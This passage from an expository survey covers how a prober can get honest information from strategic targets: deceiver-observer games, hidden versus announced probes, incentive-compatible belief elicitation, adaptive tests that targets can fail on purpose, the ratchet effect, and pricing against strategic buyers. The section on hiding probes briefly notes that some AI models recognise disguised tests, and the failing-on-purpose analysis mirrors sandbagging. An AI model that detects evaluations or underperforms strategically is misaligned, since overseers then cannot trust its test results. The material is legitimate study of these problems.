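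$$\mathbb{E}\log L = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\int_0^T \Big[ f(t)\,Y_t\,\beta_t - \tfrac12 \big(f(t)\,Y_t\big)^2 \Big]\, dt$$

The first term rises as β follows the pattern more closely. The second lowers the score if the deceiver doesn't produce the pattern. If β is a fixed fraction of the pattern throughout, the score is positive only when that fraction exceeds one half, so a weaker deception leaves the observer believing the truth.

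The deceiver minimises the cost of its job minus λ times this score. Zhou and colleagues simulated 10,000 paths for each of several values of λ, using an oscillating pattern.

| Weight on deception λ | Cost of the job | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | −97 |
| 0.025 | 0.44 | −87 |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | −78 |
| 0.075 | 1.32 | −70 |

At the highest of these weights, the job costs four times as much, but the score still overwhelmingly favors the truth. The deceiver would reproduce the pattern exactly at the maximum weight the model allows, and this weight is only 12% of that maximum. The deceiver is also preparing for an observer that knows more than the real one, because the score uses its velocity as well as its position.

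Zhou and colleagues assume the real observer has a different advantage, informants who can discover the deceiver's pattern and alter it. The observer would like to shrink the pattern to nothing, because the two explanations would then be identical and the deceiver would have no reason to add a push. But a deceiver that found its plan pointless would realise that someone had tampered with it. Zhou and colleagues therefore penalise the observer more the further the altered pattern departs from the original.

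In one set of simulations, the expected score fell from 23.2 without tampering to between 0.04 and 5 with it, depending on the form and size of the penalty. When the two sides played repeatedly, the deceiver behaved close to honestly after two rounds, provided it accepted the altered pattern each time. Few observers have informants who can rewrite the other side's plans, but most probers face the problem that the penalty represents. An intervention strong enough to remove the deception may also be obvious enough to expose the prober.

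### Seeking and hiding in the same game

In most of these models, one side learns and the other hides. In Murphy's (2026) *InfoChess*, each player does both. The game uses chess pieces but has no captures. Pieces move one square at a time, and players use them to see more of the board. Rooks and bishops give a view along their usual lines, and pawns block the opponent's view. Each turn, a player moves one piece, moves the king, and then divides 100% probability among the squares where the opponent's king might be. The score for the turn is the probability on the correct square. The game lasts 25 turns a side.

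The simplest serious player moves its pieces to uncover as many squares as possible. This maximises information gain if the opponent's king is equally likely to be on any hidden square. For example, if the king could be on any of ten squares and a move would reveal four of them, there is a 40% chance of finding it and a 60% chance of being left with six squares. The expected uncertainty falls from 3.3 bits to about 1.6. A more sophisticated player uses a neural network to estimate where the king probably is, based on the game so far, and looks there first. Each player also has a version that hides its own king by moving it to the square that a network predicts the opponent is least likely to see. In the other version, the king moves at random.

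Using the network to seek raised a player's own score, and hiding lowered its opponents' scores. The player that did both was the strongest of the hand-designed ones.

A player trained by reinforcement learning, which learned its moves from the difference in scores, beat all of them. Its toughest opponent used the network to seek but moved its king at random. The simpler seeker also did slightly better against the trained player without hiding than with it. Murphy suggests that the trained player had learned to exploit how predictable hiding is. If a king always moves to the least visible of five squares, an opponent that can identify that square knows where to look, whereas it has only a 20% chance of guessing a random move.

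The trained player was hard to predict, and late in the game its king's moves differed from the network's predictions. The network was trained on 10,000 games between players that never deliberately concealed anything. A prober that trains on unsuspecting targets may have the same weakness.

### Hiding, scheduling, explaining or forgoing a probe

A prober that doesn't want to reveal its suspicions or plans can try to hide the probe. If the target doesn't notice, it behaves as it normally would, which makes the result easier to interpret. But concealment may not last. If the target has a 10% chance of noticing each hidden check, it has a 65% chance of noticing at least one of ten. Once it notices one, it learns that the prober was suspicious and willing to deceive it. Some AI models already recognise tests that their developers meant to disguise.

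Hidden probes also harm probers who have nothing to hide. In the checking example, the target's estimate of the chance that the prober was suspicious fell to 9% when it saw no check. If the target knows that half of all checks are hidden, the estimate falls only to 21%, so a trusting prober gets less credit for not checking. A prober that uses a hidden test may also be unable to act on what it learns without exposing the test. And a hidden check can't deter, whereas the ranger's announced patrols changed the poacher's behaviour because he knew about them.

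The ethical harm of a hidden test falls mainly on the target. It can't refuse the test, ask what it's for, or explain a misleading result, even if the prober's decision matters a great deal to it. When the target is a person, the prober can reduce this harm by asking for general consent in advance and hiding only the timing. Many companies do this when they tell staff to expect fake phishing emails at some point in the year.

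*Making the probe routine* avoids deception, and it is usually the best choice when the prober will deal with many targets and can check them all with little effort. The prober can reinforce the message that the probe is routine by taking the same test, since a rule that binds both sides reveals little about what either thinks of the other. The drawback, as noted in the table, is that the prober uses checks on targets it doesn't doubt and may have too few left for those it does. A known routine also gives targets time to prepare.

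The prober can instead *explain the probe*. This helps most when the target might imagine a worse reason than the real one, for example when a buyer's insurer requires the inspection. But a prober that distrusts the target can also claim that a check is standard procedure, so the explanation changes the target's belief only if the target can verify it or the prober would be worse off for lying. Explaining what a test measures also tells the target which answers to give, so the prober may do better to explain why it is testing but not how it scores the answers.

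Finally, the prober can *forgo the probe*. It should do so whenever no likely result would change its next decision, since even a small loss of trust would then bring no benefit. It may also do so when the result would matter, if the relationship is worth more than the information and the target can see that it chose not to probe. Since the prober then doesn't learn what the probe would have shown, it should commit only as much as it could bear to lose if its trust is misplaced.

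## Asking questions that reward honest answers

Hiding, scheduling or explaining a probe changes what the target learns from it. A prober can also change what the target gains from each answer, so that it gains most by answering honestly. This is difficult when questioning is adaptive, meaning that each question depends on earlier answers. Adaptive questioning can let the prober learn the same thing with far fewer questions, but it also lets the target choose an answer that leads to a more favorable next question.

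Echenique and Prasad give an example with two questions. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how likely a subject thinks it is to rain tomorrow, and the subject thinks the chance is 30%. She first offers him a choice between a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it stays dry. To test how strongly he holds his view, she then offers the choice again, but the kind of ticket he picked now pays 75 cents and the other kind pays $1.50. Finally, she selects one of his two choices at random and pays him according to it.

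| First choice | Expected value of first ticket | Best second ticket | Expected value of second ticket | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (honest) | 0.70 | 0.75 if dry | 0.525 | 0.6125 |
| Rain (false) | 0.30 | 1.50 if dry | 1.05 | 0.675 |

The false answer costs him 40 cents on the first ticket but gains him 52.5 cents on the second. It also misleads the experimenter into thinking he puts the chance of rain between one-half and two-thirds, when his honest choices would have shown that he puts it below one-third. Anyone who gives the less likely outcome more than a 20% chance gains by lying this way. If the experimenter paid only for the second choice, everyone would gain by lying.

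She could remove the incentive to lie by fixing both questions in advance, but then she would lose the benefit of adapting.

### Undoing a predictable distortion

The experimenter can also let the subject distort his answers and then correct for the distortion herself. In the price list described at the start, she raises a sure sum until the subject says he prefers it to a lottery, and he holds out for more than the lottery is worth to him. She can correct for this only if subjects with different tastes for risk still accept different sums, which depends on how she pays them.

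Suppose the lottery is a coin toss for 1 dollar, the sure sum rises in equal steps, and the experimenter pays out one of the questions at random. The longer the subject holds out, the larger the sum he finally accepts, but the lower the chance that she picks the question in which he accepts it. With the standard utility function in Echenique and Prasad's example, anyone who values the lottery at between 25 and 50 cents does best by holding out for the full dollar. All these subjects stop at the same point, so she can't tell them apart.

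Echenique and Prasad avoid this by making the chance of paying the sure sum fall steeply from one offer to the next. If it falls steeply enough, a subject whose true value matches one of the offers refuses that offer and accepts the next. The experimenter can allow for this and work out any subject's true value to within two steps. For subjects who don't enjoy risk, cutting the chance by slightly more than half at each step is enough. But the chance is then below 1 in 500 by the tenth offer, so the subject has little to gain by answering carefully.

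The experimenter can save time with a *binary search*, which starts in the middle of the range and halves it with each answer, finding one of 1,000 sums in about ten questions. But the subject again has a reason to lie if she picks a question at random and pays him what he chose. Suppose the possible sums run from 1 to 7 dollars and he values the lottery at 3 dollars. If he is honest, she offers 4, 2 and 3 dollars, and his choices are worth 3.33 dollars to him on average. If he pretends to value the lottery at 5 dollars, she offers 4, 6 and 5 dollars, and his choices are worth 4.67 dollars on average.

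The experimenter can fix this by making the payment depend only on where the search ends. She pays the final sum with a chance that is lower for higher sums, and otherwise runs the lottery. The subject then gains nothing by steering the search through generous offers. He still overstates his value by about a step, as he did when the offers rose one at a time, and she can correct for it in the same way. Unfortunately, binary search saves the most time on long lists, where a chance that halves with each higher sum soon becomes negligible.

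### Learning beliefs about many outcomes

A prober often wants to know the probabilities the target assigns to more than two outcomes. Echenique and Prasad call a method for this kind of problem *incentive compatible* if, with high probability, the target can gain at most a tiny amount by lying. The method must also get close to the truth when the target is honest.

The most reliable approach is to design a reward for every possible belief, so that a subject always prefers the rewards designed for beliefs closer to his own. The experimenter offers him two rewards, keeps the one he prefers, compares it with the next, and continues until one is left, which she pays him. If he rejects a reward he prefers, he gives up the chance to receive it and gains nothing, so he has no reason to lie. But this can require many comparisons. With probabilities in steps of 5%, there are 1,771 possible beliefs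 about four outcomes and about ten million about ten outcomes.

A much faster method runs a separate binary search for each outcome, asking whether the subject would rather have 1 dollar if it happens or some sure sum. But if the experimenter pays only for the last choice, the subject will answer as if the last outcome were almost certain, because she will then offer him nearly a dollar for sure. He does this whatever he believes, so she can't correct his answers to recover his beliefs. Putting the outcomes in random order doesn't help, since he can wait until she reaches the last one before answering this way.

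Echenique and Prasad solve this with a *scoring rule*, a formula that pays according to a stated belief and what then happens, and pays most on average when the stated belief is the true one. They use the spherical rule, which for a stated belief β over *n* outcomes pays

$$\frac{\beta_i}{\sqrt{\beta_1^2 + \beta_2^2 + \dots + \beta_n^2}}$$

if outcome *i* happens. A subject who thinks rain is 30% likely expects 0.762 from the payments designed for that belief. He expects 0.707 from those designed for a 50% chance of rain, and 0.729 from those designed for 10%.

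The experimenter infers the subject's belief from his choices instead of asking him to state it. She keeps a set of all the beliefs that fit his answers so far, chooses two of them using a random direction, and asks which of the two corresponding sets of payments he would rather have. His choice shows which of the two beliefs is closer to his own, so she discards every belief that would have led to the other choice. At the end she pays him according to his last choice.

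By then, only very similar beliefs remain, so an honest subject chooses between two sets of payments that are both nearly ideal for him. A subject who has lied substantially has made the experimenter discard his true belief, and he has to choose between payments designed for beliefs he doesn't hold. With four outcomes and an error of at most 5 percentage points, lying can gain a subject only about 0.0003, on payments of up to 1.

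The number of questions grows no faster than

$$n^{3/2}\log n \times \max\left\{\log\frac{n}{\varepsilon},\ \log\frac{1}{\tau}\right\}$$

where ε is the largest error the experimenter will accept and τ is the most the subject can gain by lying. The separate binary searches need a number that grows like *n* log(*n*/ε), so honesty multiplies the number of questions by roughly √*n* log *n*. Halving the permitted error adds a fixed number of questions instead of doubling the total.

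This works only if the experimenter can eventually observe the outcome. She can check a belief about tomorrow's weather, but not a claim about what the subject likes. Echenique and Prasad show that comparing every possibility also works for many kinds of preference, but they don't find a similarly fast method.

### Targets that can fail on purpose

Many probers can't pay for each answer. An employer testing an applicant, for example, can only decide whether the applicant passes. Deb and Stewart (2018) study this situation in *Optimal adaptive testing*. The prober announces a series of tasks, each of which may depend on earlier results, and a rule for passing or failing the target at the end. The target knows its own ability and wants only to pass. On each task it chooses an effort between 0 and 1 that the prober can't see, and its chance of success is its effort multiplied by its ability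 on that task.

*Full effort* means an effort of 1. Effort doesn't reduce a target's payoff, so a target holds back only if that makes it more likely to pass. It can always fail on purpose, but it can't succeed more often than its ability allows. The prober gains 1 for passing a good type, loses 1 for passing a bad type, and gets 0 for failing either.

If the target always tried, the prober should use the most informative task, as David Blackwell's work in the 1950s implies. One task is more informative than another if the prober could reproduce the second task's results by randomly altering the results of the first. This advice can fail when the target might not try, as Deb and Stewart show with a single-round example.

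| Type | Prior probability | Succeeds at task A | Succeeds at task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First good type | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| Second good type | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Bad type | 50% | 40% | 40% |

Task A is more informative because if the prober recorded 10% of its successes and 60% of its failures as successes, it would get exactly the success rates of task B.

On task A, the good types together succeed 38% of the time and the bad type 40%, so failure is weak evidence that the target is good. If the target always tried, the prober's best rule would be to pass targets that fail, for an expected gain of 0.31 − 0.30 = 0.01. But once the target knows this rule, every type fails on purpose and passes, and the gain falls to 0. Passing targets that succeed at task A would lose 0.01. On task B, the good types succeed 41% of the time, slightly more often than the bad type, so the prober can pass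 targets that succeed. Every type then tries, and the prober gains 0.205 − 0.20 = 0.005. Task B is therefore better for the prober even though it is less informative, because rewarding success gives the target a reason to try.

### When the most informative task is still best

This problem can't arise under *group monotonicity*, which means that on every task, with full effort, each good type is at least as likely to succeed as each bad type. Neither task in the example satisfies this, because the bad type does better than the second good type on task A and better than the first on task B.

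Deb and Stewart prove that if group monotonicity holds and one task is more informative than all the others, the prober should use that task throughout. The target then always tries, and the prober passes the target if it succeeds more than a fixed number of times.

With a single task, any type can fail on purpose, so the prober can learn only by rewarding success. Every type then tries, and the good types succeed at least as often as the bad ones.

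When a test has several tasks, a target might fail an early one to get easier ones later. Suppose a test includes a less informative task. The prober could replace it with the most informative task and randomise what follows, so that the new results lead to the same later tasks and verdicts as often as the old ones did. If the target always tried, the test would then work as well as before. But a target that fails on purpose might now be treated, by chance, as if it had succeeded, and other types might change their plans. Deb and Stewart show that, under a condition called group monotonicity, the prober can choose the randomisation so that no good type becomes less likely to pass and no bad type becomes more likely to. Repeating the replacement produces a test that uses the same task throughout, so failing can't make later tasks easier.

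Unlike the ranger with her patrols, the prober doesn't need to commit to this test in advance, because it would make the same choices if it picked each task and the final verdict as it went along.

Under group monotonicity, a task can be the most informative in the sense this result needs without meeting Blackwell's stricter definition. It only has to be better at separating good types from bad ones, and which types count as good depends on which ones the prober wants to pass. Suppose three types succeed 90%, 80% and 20% of the time on one task, and 40%, 20% and 10% on another. The first task is more informative if the prober wants to pass the top two types, but not if it wants to pass only the top type, because the first task barely distinguishes that type from the second.

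A partial converse also holds. If a bad type does better than a good type on some task, then for some prior beliefs the prober shouldn't use that task every time, even when the only alternative is less informative. The bad type can match the good type's success rate by sometimes failing on purpose, so it can pass at least as often as the good type under any scoring rule. If the prober is almost sure that it faces one of these two types, repeating the task is therefore useless, and it does better with a task that favours the good type, even a noisy one.

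When no single task is the most informative, deliberate failure can help the prober. Another of Deb and Stewart's examples has three rounds and two kinds of task. An expert always succeeds at the first kind and succeeds 50% of the time at the second. An ordinary good type succeeds 50% of the time at both, and a bad type succeeds 50% of the time at the first and 40% at the second. The prior probabilities of the three types are 6%, 44% and 50%, respectively. If everyone tried, the best test would be to set the second kind of task three times and pass those who succeed at least twice, for an expected gain of 0.074.

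The prober can do better by passing a target that succeeds at the first task three times in a row, or one that fails twice and then succeeds at the second task. The expert takes the first route and always passes. The other two fail twice on purpose, and one passes 50% of the time and the other 40%. This test raises the prober's gain to 0.08.

Deliberate failure can also let a target choose how the prober tests it. Suppose the tasks are fixed, and every type can succeed at the first. One good type always succeeds at the second task, another always succeeds at the third, and everyone else has a 50% chance on each. If the prober passes anyone who succeeds at either of the last two, all the good types pass, but so do 75% of the bad ones. The prober can instead treat success on the first task as a request to be judged on the second, and failure as a request to be judged on the third. All the good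 types still pass, but only half of the bad ones do.

These results assume that every type wants to pass. If the bad types would rather fail, perhaps because failing leads to a job they prefer, the prober may do best with an easy task that everyone can do equally well, because the good types will nearly always succeed and the bad ones will choose to fail. A prober therefore needs to know which verdict the target wants before relying on these results.

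### Experiments in which participants compete

Agents can distort a test in ways other than holding back. *Incentive-Compatible Experimental Design* considers a firm that tries out two marketing agencies on randomly chosen customers and gives a contract to the one that earns the higher average profit. The firm wants each agency to take its *natural action*, the campaign that would earn the most on average if there were no contest.

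In one example, the better agency earns an average of 9 per customer, with a variance of 1. The weaker agency can run a campaign that earns 2 on average with a variance of 20, or one that earns 1.5 with a variance of 100. If each agency gets one customer, the weaker one wins about 6% of the time with the first campaign and 23% with the second. It has little to lose by choosing the riskier campaign, because coming a close second is worth nothing.

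A stronger agency may have the opposite incentive, to play safe and hide how good it is. Suppose each agency gets 25 customers, the rival earns an average of 1 per customer, and the standard deviation of profit per customer is the square of the average. An agency that could earn an average of 5 per customer would win 79% of the time if it aimed for 5, but 89% of the time if it aimed for 2.

The paper proposes scoring each agency by minus one divided by its average profit. In large samples, this score varies by about the same amount whatever campaign an agency runs, so the paper concludes that each agency will simply aim for the highest average. This can't work as described, because when both averages are positive, the new score picks the same winner as the old one and so creates the same incentives. For example, averages of 2 and 5 give scores of −0.5 and −0.2, so the agency with the higher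 average still wins. The apparent improvement comes from approximating the same probability in a different way. If an agency makes a loss, its score becomes positive and it beats any profitable rival.

To change the incentives, the firm has to change who wins or what the agencies receive. For example, it could pay both agencies in proportion to their results. An agency that cares only about its average income would then run its best campaign.

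The paper's design for campaigns that spread by word of mouth changes who wins. Suppose a campaign's effect is half as strong on customers whose purchases count towards the rival's score. An agency can choose between two campaigns. The first adds 3 purchases per customer in the agency's own group and none elsewhere. The second would add 2 per customer in each group if all the purchases counted towards the agency's score. The second is worth more to the firm, 4 against 3. But in the contest, it adds 2 to the agency's score and 1 to the rival's, so the agency gains a lead of only 1. The first campaign gives it a lead of 3, so the agency prefers that one.

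The firm can fix this by measuring purchases in two separate groups, each with some customers assigned to each agency. In each group, it uses the average purchases of each agency's customers to work out the effect of each campaign on that group. It can then credit each agency with everything its campaign achieved. The firm has to know how much weaker a campaign's effect is on the rival's customers, and the calculation fails if it is no weaker.

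### Targets that can dress up for a test

In Deb and Stewart's model, a target can hide its ability but can't exaggerate it. In *Testing under Strategic Manipulation*, Qiu and Shan (2026) study targets that can make themselves look better at a cost. Their prober wants to pass as many qualified targets as possible without passing any unqualified ones.

With one criterion, the prober can counter faking by raising the pass mark. Suppose a target needs 60 points to be qualified, gains 1 unit of utility from passing, and loses 0.1 units for each point it fakes. If the pass mark is 70, an unqualified target would lose more by faking than it would gain by passing. A qualified target with a true score of 63 will fake the 7 points it needs, because it loses only 0.7 units. The prober gets the right result, but some qualified targets have to lose utility by exaggerating.

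Testing for two criteria is harder than testing for one, because a target can change its appearance between tests. European banks report one measure of their capital every quarter and a measure of their liquid assets every month. Some have reduced their liquid assets just before the end of the quarter to improve the capital measure, then built them up again. A bank that does this can pass both tests without ever meeting both criteria at once.

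Testing in a random, undisclosed order makes this riskier, but also makes passing harder for qualified targets. Qiu and Shan prove that if every target has to follow the same procedure, the prober does best with a fixed, known order and stricter tests, though some qualified targets still fail. The prober can pass every qualified target by offering two procedures with different tests, each strict enough to exclude every unqualified target, and asking each target which it prefers. It doesn't need to check whether the answer is honest, because an unqualified target gains nothing from either procedure.

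The advice changes if the target's efforts improve it rather than just its appearance, as when a student learns the material. The prober then wants the target to meet both criteria. Giving the tests in a random, undisclosed order achieves this, provided the two criteria don't require nearly opposite changes. A target that doesn't know which test comes first then does best to prepare for both.

The prober has to know how much manipulation costs. In the example with one criterion, if faking a point cost 0.05 instead of 0.1, anyone with a true score between 50 and 70 would fake enough points to reach 70. Adding more tests wouldn't solve the problem. Qiu and Shan find that repeating the tests raises the cost of passing for targets who adjust to them one at a time, including qualified targets, and so removes the advantage of a fixed order.

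### Whether people respond to the incentives

All these methods assume that targets work out which answer pays best. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, review experiments that test this assumption. They conclude that the most popular ways of asking people for their beliefs fail, and that the payments discourage honest reports.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, 2022) tested the *binarized scoring rule*, which many economists use because it should reward honest answers whatever a person's attitude to risk. The experimenters choose a red or a blue urn at random, and participants report how likely they think it is that the urn is red. A report of *q* gives a chance of winning 8 dollars equal to 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the urn is red and 1 − *q*² if it is blue. The table shows what a participant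 faces when the true chance of red is 80%.

| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The experimenters told participants the true chance, so an honest report would repeat it. Each version had about 60 participants. Those who saw the payment figures gave more false reports than those who didn't, and their errors leaned towards 50%. In a version where participants learned about the payments only from feedback after each round, false reports were at first as rare as without the figures, but became more common as the feedback accumulated. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning removed the lean towards 50%, but many reports were still false. When the experimenters asked people only to choose among the pairs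 of chances, without reporting a belief, a large majority didn't choose the best pair.

*Belief Elicitation*, an earlier working paper by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, reports an error rate of over 40% when participants had full information about the payments. Only 15% of those participants were consistently honest. Such errors can change a study's conclusions. When the researchers repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition without showing the payment figures, they found that men were more overconfident than women, as the original study had. When they showed the figures, the difference disappeared.

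Other researchers have found fewer problems. Healy and Kagel had participants work in teams and found very little sign of manipulation in their chat messages. False reports were rare on easy questions, even under the binarized rule. On hard questions, they attributed the errors to confusion and mistakes. Most participants told the truth even when the payments didn't reward it. In an attempt to repeat the result of Danz and colleagues, the answers depended on the design of the screen. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared several methods online. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of their study, the more complex methods didn't always produce better data than simply asking.

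These results suggest that many people answer honestly by default and that complicated payment rules can discourage this. A prober dealing with people should first try its method on questions whose honest answers it knows. It can also tell them that honesty pays best, if that is true, and leave out the payment formula. The formula wouldn't confuse a target that can reliably calculate expected payoffs, but such a target would notice how little a small lie costs. Reporting 70% when it believes 80% lowers its chance of winning 8 dollars by one percentage point, an average loss of 8 cents. If the target would gain more than that by making the prober believe the false figure, it should lie.

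## Keeping a target honest over repeated rounds

A prober can reward honesty in the round when it asks and still get a false answer, because the target is also thinking about later rounds. Losing 8 cents by lying is a small loss if the prober will use the answer to set the target's terms for years. For example, a factory that beats this year's quota may get a higher one next year, and a buyer who pays without hesitating may see the price rise.

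### The ratchet effect

Economists first studied this problem in planned economies. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, observed that planners almost everywhere base future targets partly on current performance, so an enterprise must weigh a bonus today against a harder target tomorrow. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, studied a planner that can't commit to a rule for revising targets. In the resulting *ratchet effect*, firms produce less than they could because producing more would lead to more demanding terms later.

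Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, showed how much it interferes with learning. In their model, a regulator pays a firm to carry out a project in each of two periods. The cost depends on the firm's natural efficiency, which only the firm knows, and on how hard its manager works to cut costs. The regulator sees only the final cost. After the first period, it updates its beliefs and offers the terms that now suit it best.

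Suppose that cutting costs by *e* takes effort worth *e*²/2 to the manager, and that the first contract lets the firm keep whatever it saves. The firm then does best to cut costs by 1. If it cuts them by only 0.9, it looks like a firm that is naturally 0.1 less efficient. The firm loses only 0.005 by doing this, because the manager saves nearly as much effort as the firm gives up in money. In the second period, the regulator thinks it knows the firm's efficiency, so it sets a target that it believes requires a cut of 1 and pays 0.5 to cover the effort. The firm can meet that target with a cut of only 0.9, which takes effort worth 0.405, so it keeps the remaining 0.095.

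The regulator could offer a bonus for the lower cost in the first period, which would need to be at least 0.09 to make honesty worthwhile if both periods count equally. But the less efficient firm could then match the lower cost at a loss of 0.005, collect the bonus and quit before the second period. It would lose nothing by quitting, since the regulator would have left it with no profit in that period. Laffont and Tirole prove that if efficiency can take any value in a range, no first-period contract makes every type of firm reveal its efficiency.

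Different types of firm therefore choose the same cost. In the simplest equilibria, these are firms of similar efficiency, and any two cost levels in use must be some minimum distance apart. With the numbers above, that distance is 1, as much as the whole saving. When the regulator is already fairly sure how efficient the firm is, it does best either to have nearly all types produce at the same cost or to use a much more complicated scheme in which very different types still behave alike.

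A regulator that could commit itself would offer the same contract in both periods and ignore what it learned from the first. The direction of the distortion also depends on who will use the result. Laffont and Tirole contrast their firm, which may try to look inefficient, with the worker in Bengt Holmström's model, who tries to look good because competing employers base pay on past performance.

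### How long a test has to last

Commitment can also let a prober use what it learns, if the commitment makes the target lose more by lying than it gains. Suppose a buyer values a good at 0.8 in every round, and values a gain in the next round at 0.9 of the same gain now. The seller announces that it will charge 0.6 for ten test rounds. If the buyer refuses every time, the price will drop to 0.2 from round 11 through round 100. Otherwise it will stay at 0.6.

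With ten test rounds, the buyer gives up 0.2 in each one by refusing to buy, a loss of 1.30 after discounting. She then saves 0.4 in every later round, which is worth 1.39 after discounting, so she refuses. With eleven test rounds, refusing would cost her 1.37 and gain her only 1.26, so she buys from the start. The extra round raises the seller's total income from 18 to 60.

The length of test that makes honesty pay depends heavily on the buyer's patience.

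| Value of the next round relative to this one | Test rounds needed, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 55 |
| 1 | 67 |

Longer tests cost the seller money when the buyer really has a low value. A buyer who values the good at 0.3 buys nothing until the price drops to 0.2, so 11 test rounds cost the seller 2.2 in lost sales and 67 rounds cost it 13.4. The test must also be longer if the seller plans to charge an honest buyer more. If the seller raised the price to 0.8 after she accepted 0.6, it would need 14 test rounds instead of 11 for the buyer with a discount factor of 0.9.

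### Comparing the seller with one who faces an honest buyer

Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, turned this problem into a theory of learning. They had online advertising in mind, where the same advertiser may buy thousands of slots a day and is often the only bidder. The seller announces its pricing algorithm, and the buyer responds in whatever way is best for her over all *T* rounds. If her value is always *v*, the seller's *strategic regret* is

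$$Tv - \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t p_t$$

where *p*<sub>t</sub> is the price in round *t*, and *a*<sub>t</sub> is 1 if she buys and 0 if she doesn't. This compares the seller's income with what it would have earned by charging an honest buyer her full value every time.

Even policy regret can be small when a lie does a lot of damage. Suppose the buyer values the good at 0.8 but refuses every price above 0.01. A seller using a standard learning algorithm will soon charge about 0.01, so its external regret is small. Its policy regret is also small, because the buyer follows the same rule whatever the seller does. But its strategic regret is nearly 0.8 a round.

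For a buyer with a fixed value, Amin and colleagues propose an algorithm that starts at a price of 1, lowers it by a small percentage after each refusal, and keeps it fixed once the buyer accepts. With 10,000 rounds, the recommended step is about 1%. An honest buyer who values the good at 0.8 would refuse 23 times and accept at 0.795. A strategic buyer with a discount factor of 0.9 would refuse nine more times and accept at 0.727, because by refusing again she would lose 0.073 immediately and save only about 0.007 in each later round. The seller would earn about 750 less from her than the 8,000 it could have earned.

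Smaller steps would make holding out less attractive, but the seller would wait longer for its first sale. With the recommended step, strategic regret grows no faster than *T*<sub>γ</sub>√*T*, where *T*<sub>γ</sub> is the sum of the buyer's discount factors over all *T* rounds. This sum measures how far ahead she effectively looks. For a discount factor of 0.9 per round, it is about 10 rounds.

A second algorithm handles a buyer whose value varies randomly from round to round. It works in phases that double in length. In each phase, the seller tries every price on a list for a set number of rounds, then charges the most profitable one for the rest of the phase. After the trials, the buyer has no reason to lie, since her choices no longer affect later prices. She may lie during the trials, so the seller runs them for longer than an accurate estimate would otherwise require. If the buyer's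 effective horizon is *T*<sup>1/4</sup>, such as 10 rounds out of 10,000, the bound on regret grows roughly like √*T*. The bound assumes that small changes in price don't cause large jumps in how often the buyer would honestly accept.

### Why a patient buyer is so expensive

Amin and colleagues also prove that for every pricing algorithm, some buyer causes a strategic regret of at least *T*<sub>γ</sub>/12. If the buyer doesn't discount the future, *T*<sub>γ</sub> equals the number of rounds, *T*, so the regret grows in proportion to *T*.

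The proof turns the series of sales into a single sale. The seller asks the buyer her value, works out what a strategic buyer with that value would have done in the repeated game, and picks one of that game's rounds at random, giving more weight to the rounds she cares about more. The seller then sells on that round's terms. The buyer has no reason to misstate her value, because the choices worked out from her true value are already the best ones for her.

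So if the seller could avoid large losses over many rounds, it could also avoid them in a single sale, which is impossible. A single sale at a fixed price *p* loses 1 − *p* on a buyer who values the good at 1, and nearly *p* on one who values it at slightly less than *p*. The larger of these losses is at least about a half. Choosing the price at random reduces the worst loss but can't remove it.

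The seller can still quickly get a good estimate of the buyer's value if it draws each price at random, regardless of her responses, because she then has no reason to lie. But once it promises to use the estimate, she has a reason to distort it. If the buyer is patient, the seller can't both learn her value and act on her answers while keeping nearly all the profit.

### Better pricing algorithms

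*Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2014) shows that over *T* rounds, any scheme of steadily falling prices loses revenue that grows at least as fast as √*T*, even when the buyer is honest. Binary search would find her value much faster, but a strategic buyer could bring the price below half her value by lying once.

Their solution uses a fast search but repeats any refused price for *r* rounds before going lower. The search raises the price in equal steps until the buyer refuses, then searches the last gap with smaller steps. The steps shrink from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256, so the search needs few refusals. With a discount factor of 0.9 and *r* set to 75, the buyer has no reason to refuse a price more than about 0.004 below her value. The table compares the two methods for a buyer who values the good at 0.8. For the fast search,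 *r* is 75 in the shorter relationship and 120 in the longer one.

| Rounds | Most the seller could earn | Loss with falling prices | Limit on loss with repeated refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 750 | 340 |
| 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 7,900 | 610 |

To choose *r* well, the seller has to know roughly how patient the buyer is. It also has to know how many rounds there will be. *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (Drutsa, 2017) removes the second requirement. Earlier work had shown that without a known end date, a seller can't rely on a search that treats each refusal as final, even if it repeats refused prices. One solution is to return to higher prices later. Drutsa's algorithm instead never lowers its price, so a buyer who refuses can delay an increase but can't cause a cut. If the buyer is impatient enough, the algorithm's regret grows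 like log log *T*, the slowest rate possible with simple prices even when the buyer is honest.

Sellers can do better still by replacing the single price with two options, as Zuo (2026) proposes in *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing*. Suppose the seller has learned that the buyer values the good at between 0.5 and 1. It offers her a choice between paying 0.625 for the good and paying 0.25 for a 50% chance of getting it. She prefers the first option if her value is above 0.75 and the second if it is below. Either choice halves the range and earns the seller something, whereas a single price of 0.75 would earn nothing if she refused. Instead of a 50% chance, the seller could offer a fraction of the good or a lower level of service.

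The seller repeats each menu long enough to make lying unprofitable, then offers a new one for the narrower range. The loss per round shrinks with the range. Total regret grows in proportion to *T*<sub>γ</sub>, so it stays below a constant if the discount factor is fixed, however long the relationship lasts. Zuo also proves that no menu can beat this rate.

Zuo shows, however, that a seller could replace any adaptive menu scheme, without losing income, with one that asks for the buyer's value at the start and commits to a full schedule of terms for each answer. When the seller and buyer discount the future equally, the best such schedule is the same fixed price in every round. Economists call this *false dynamics*, because the relationship is repeated but the best plan makes no use of the repetition.

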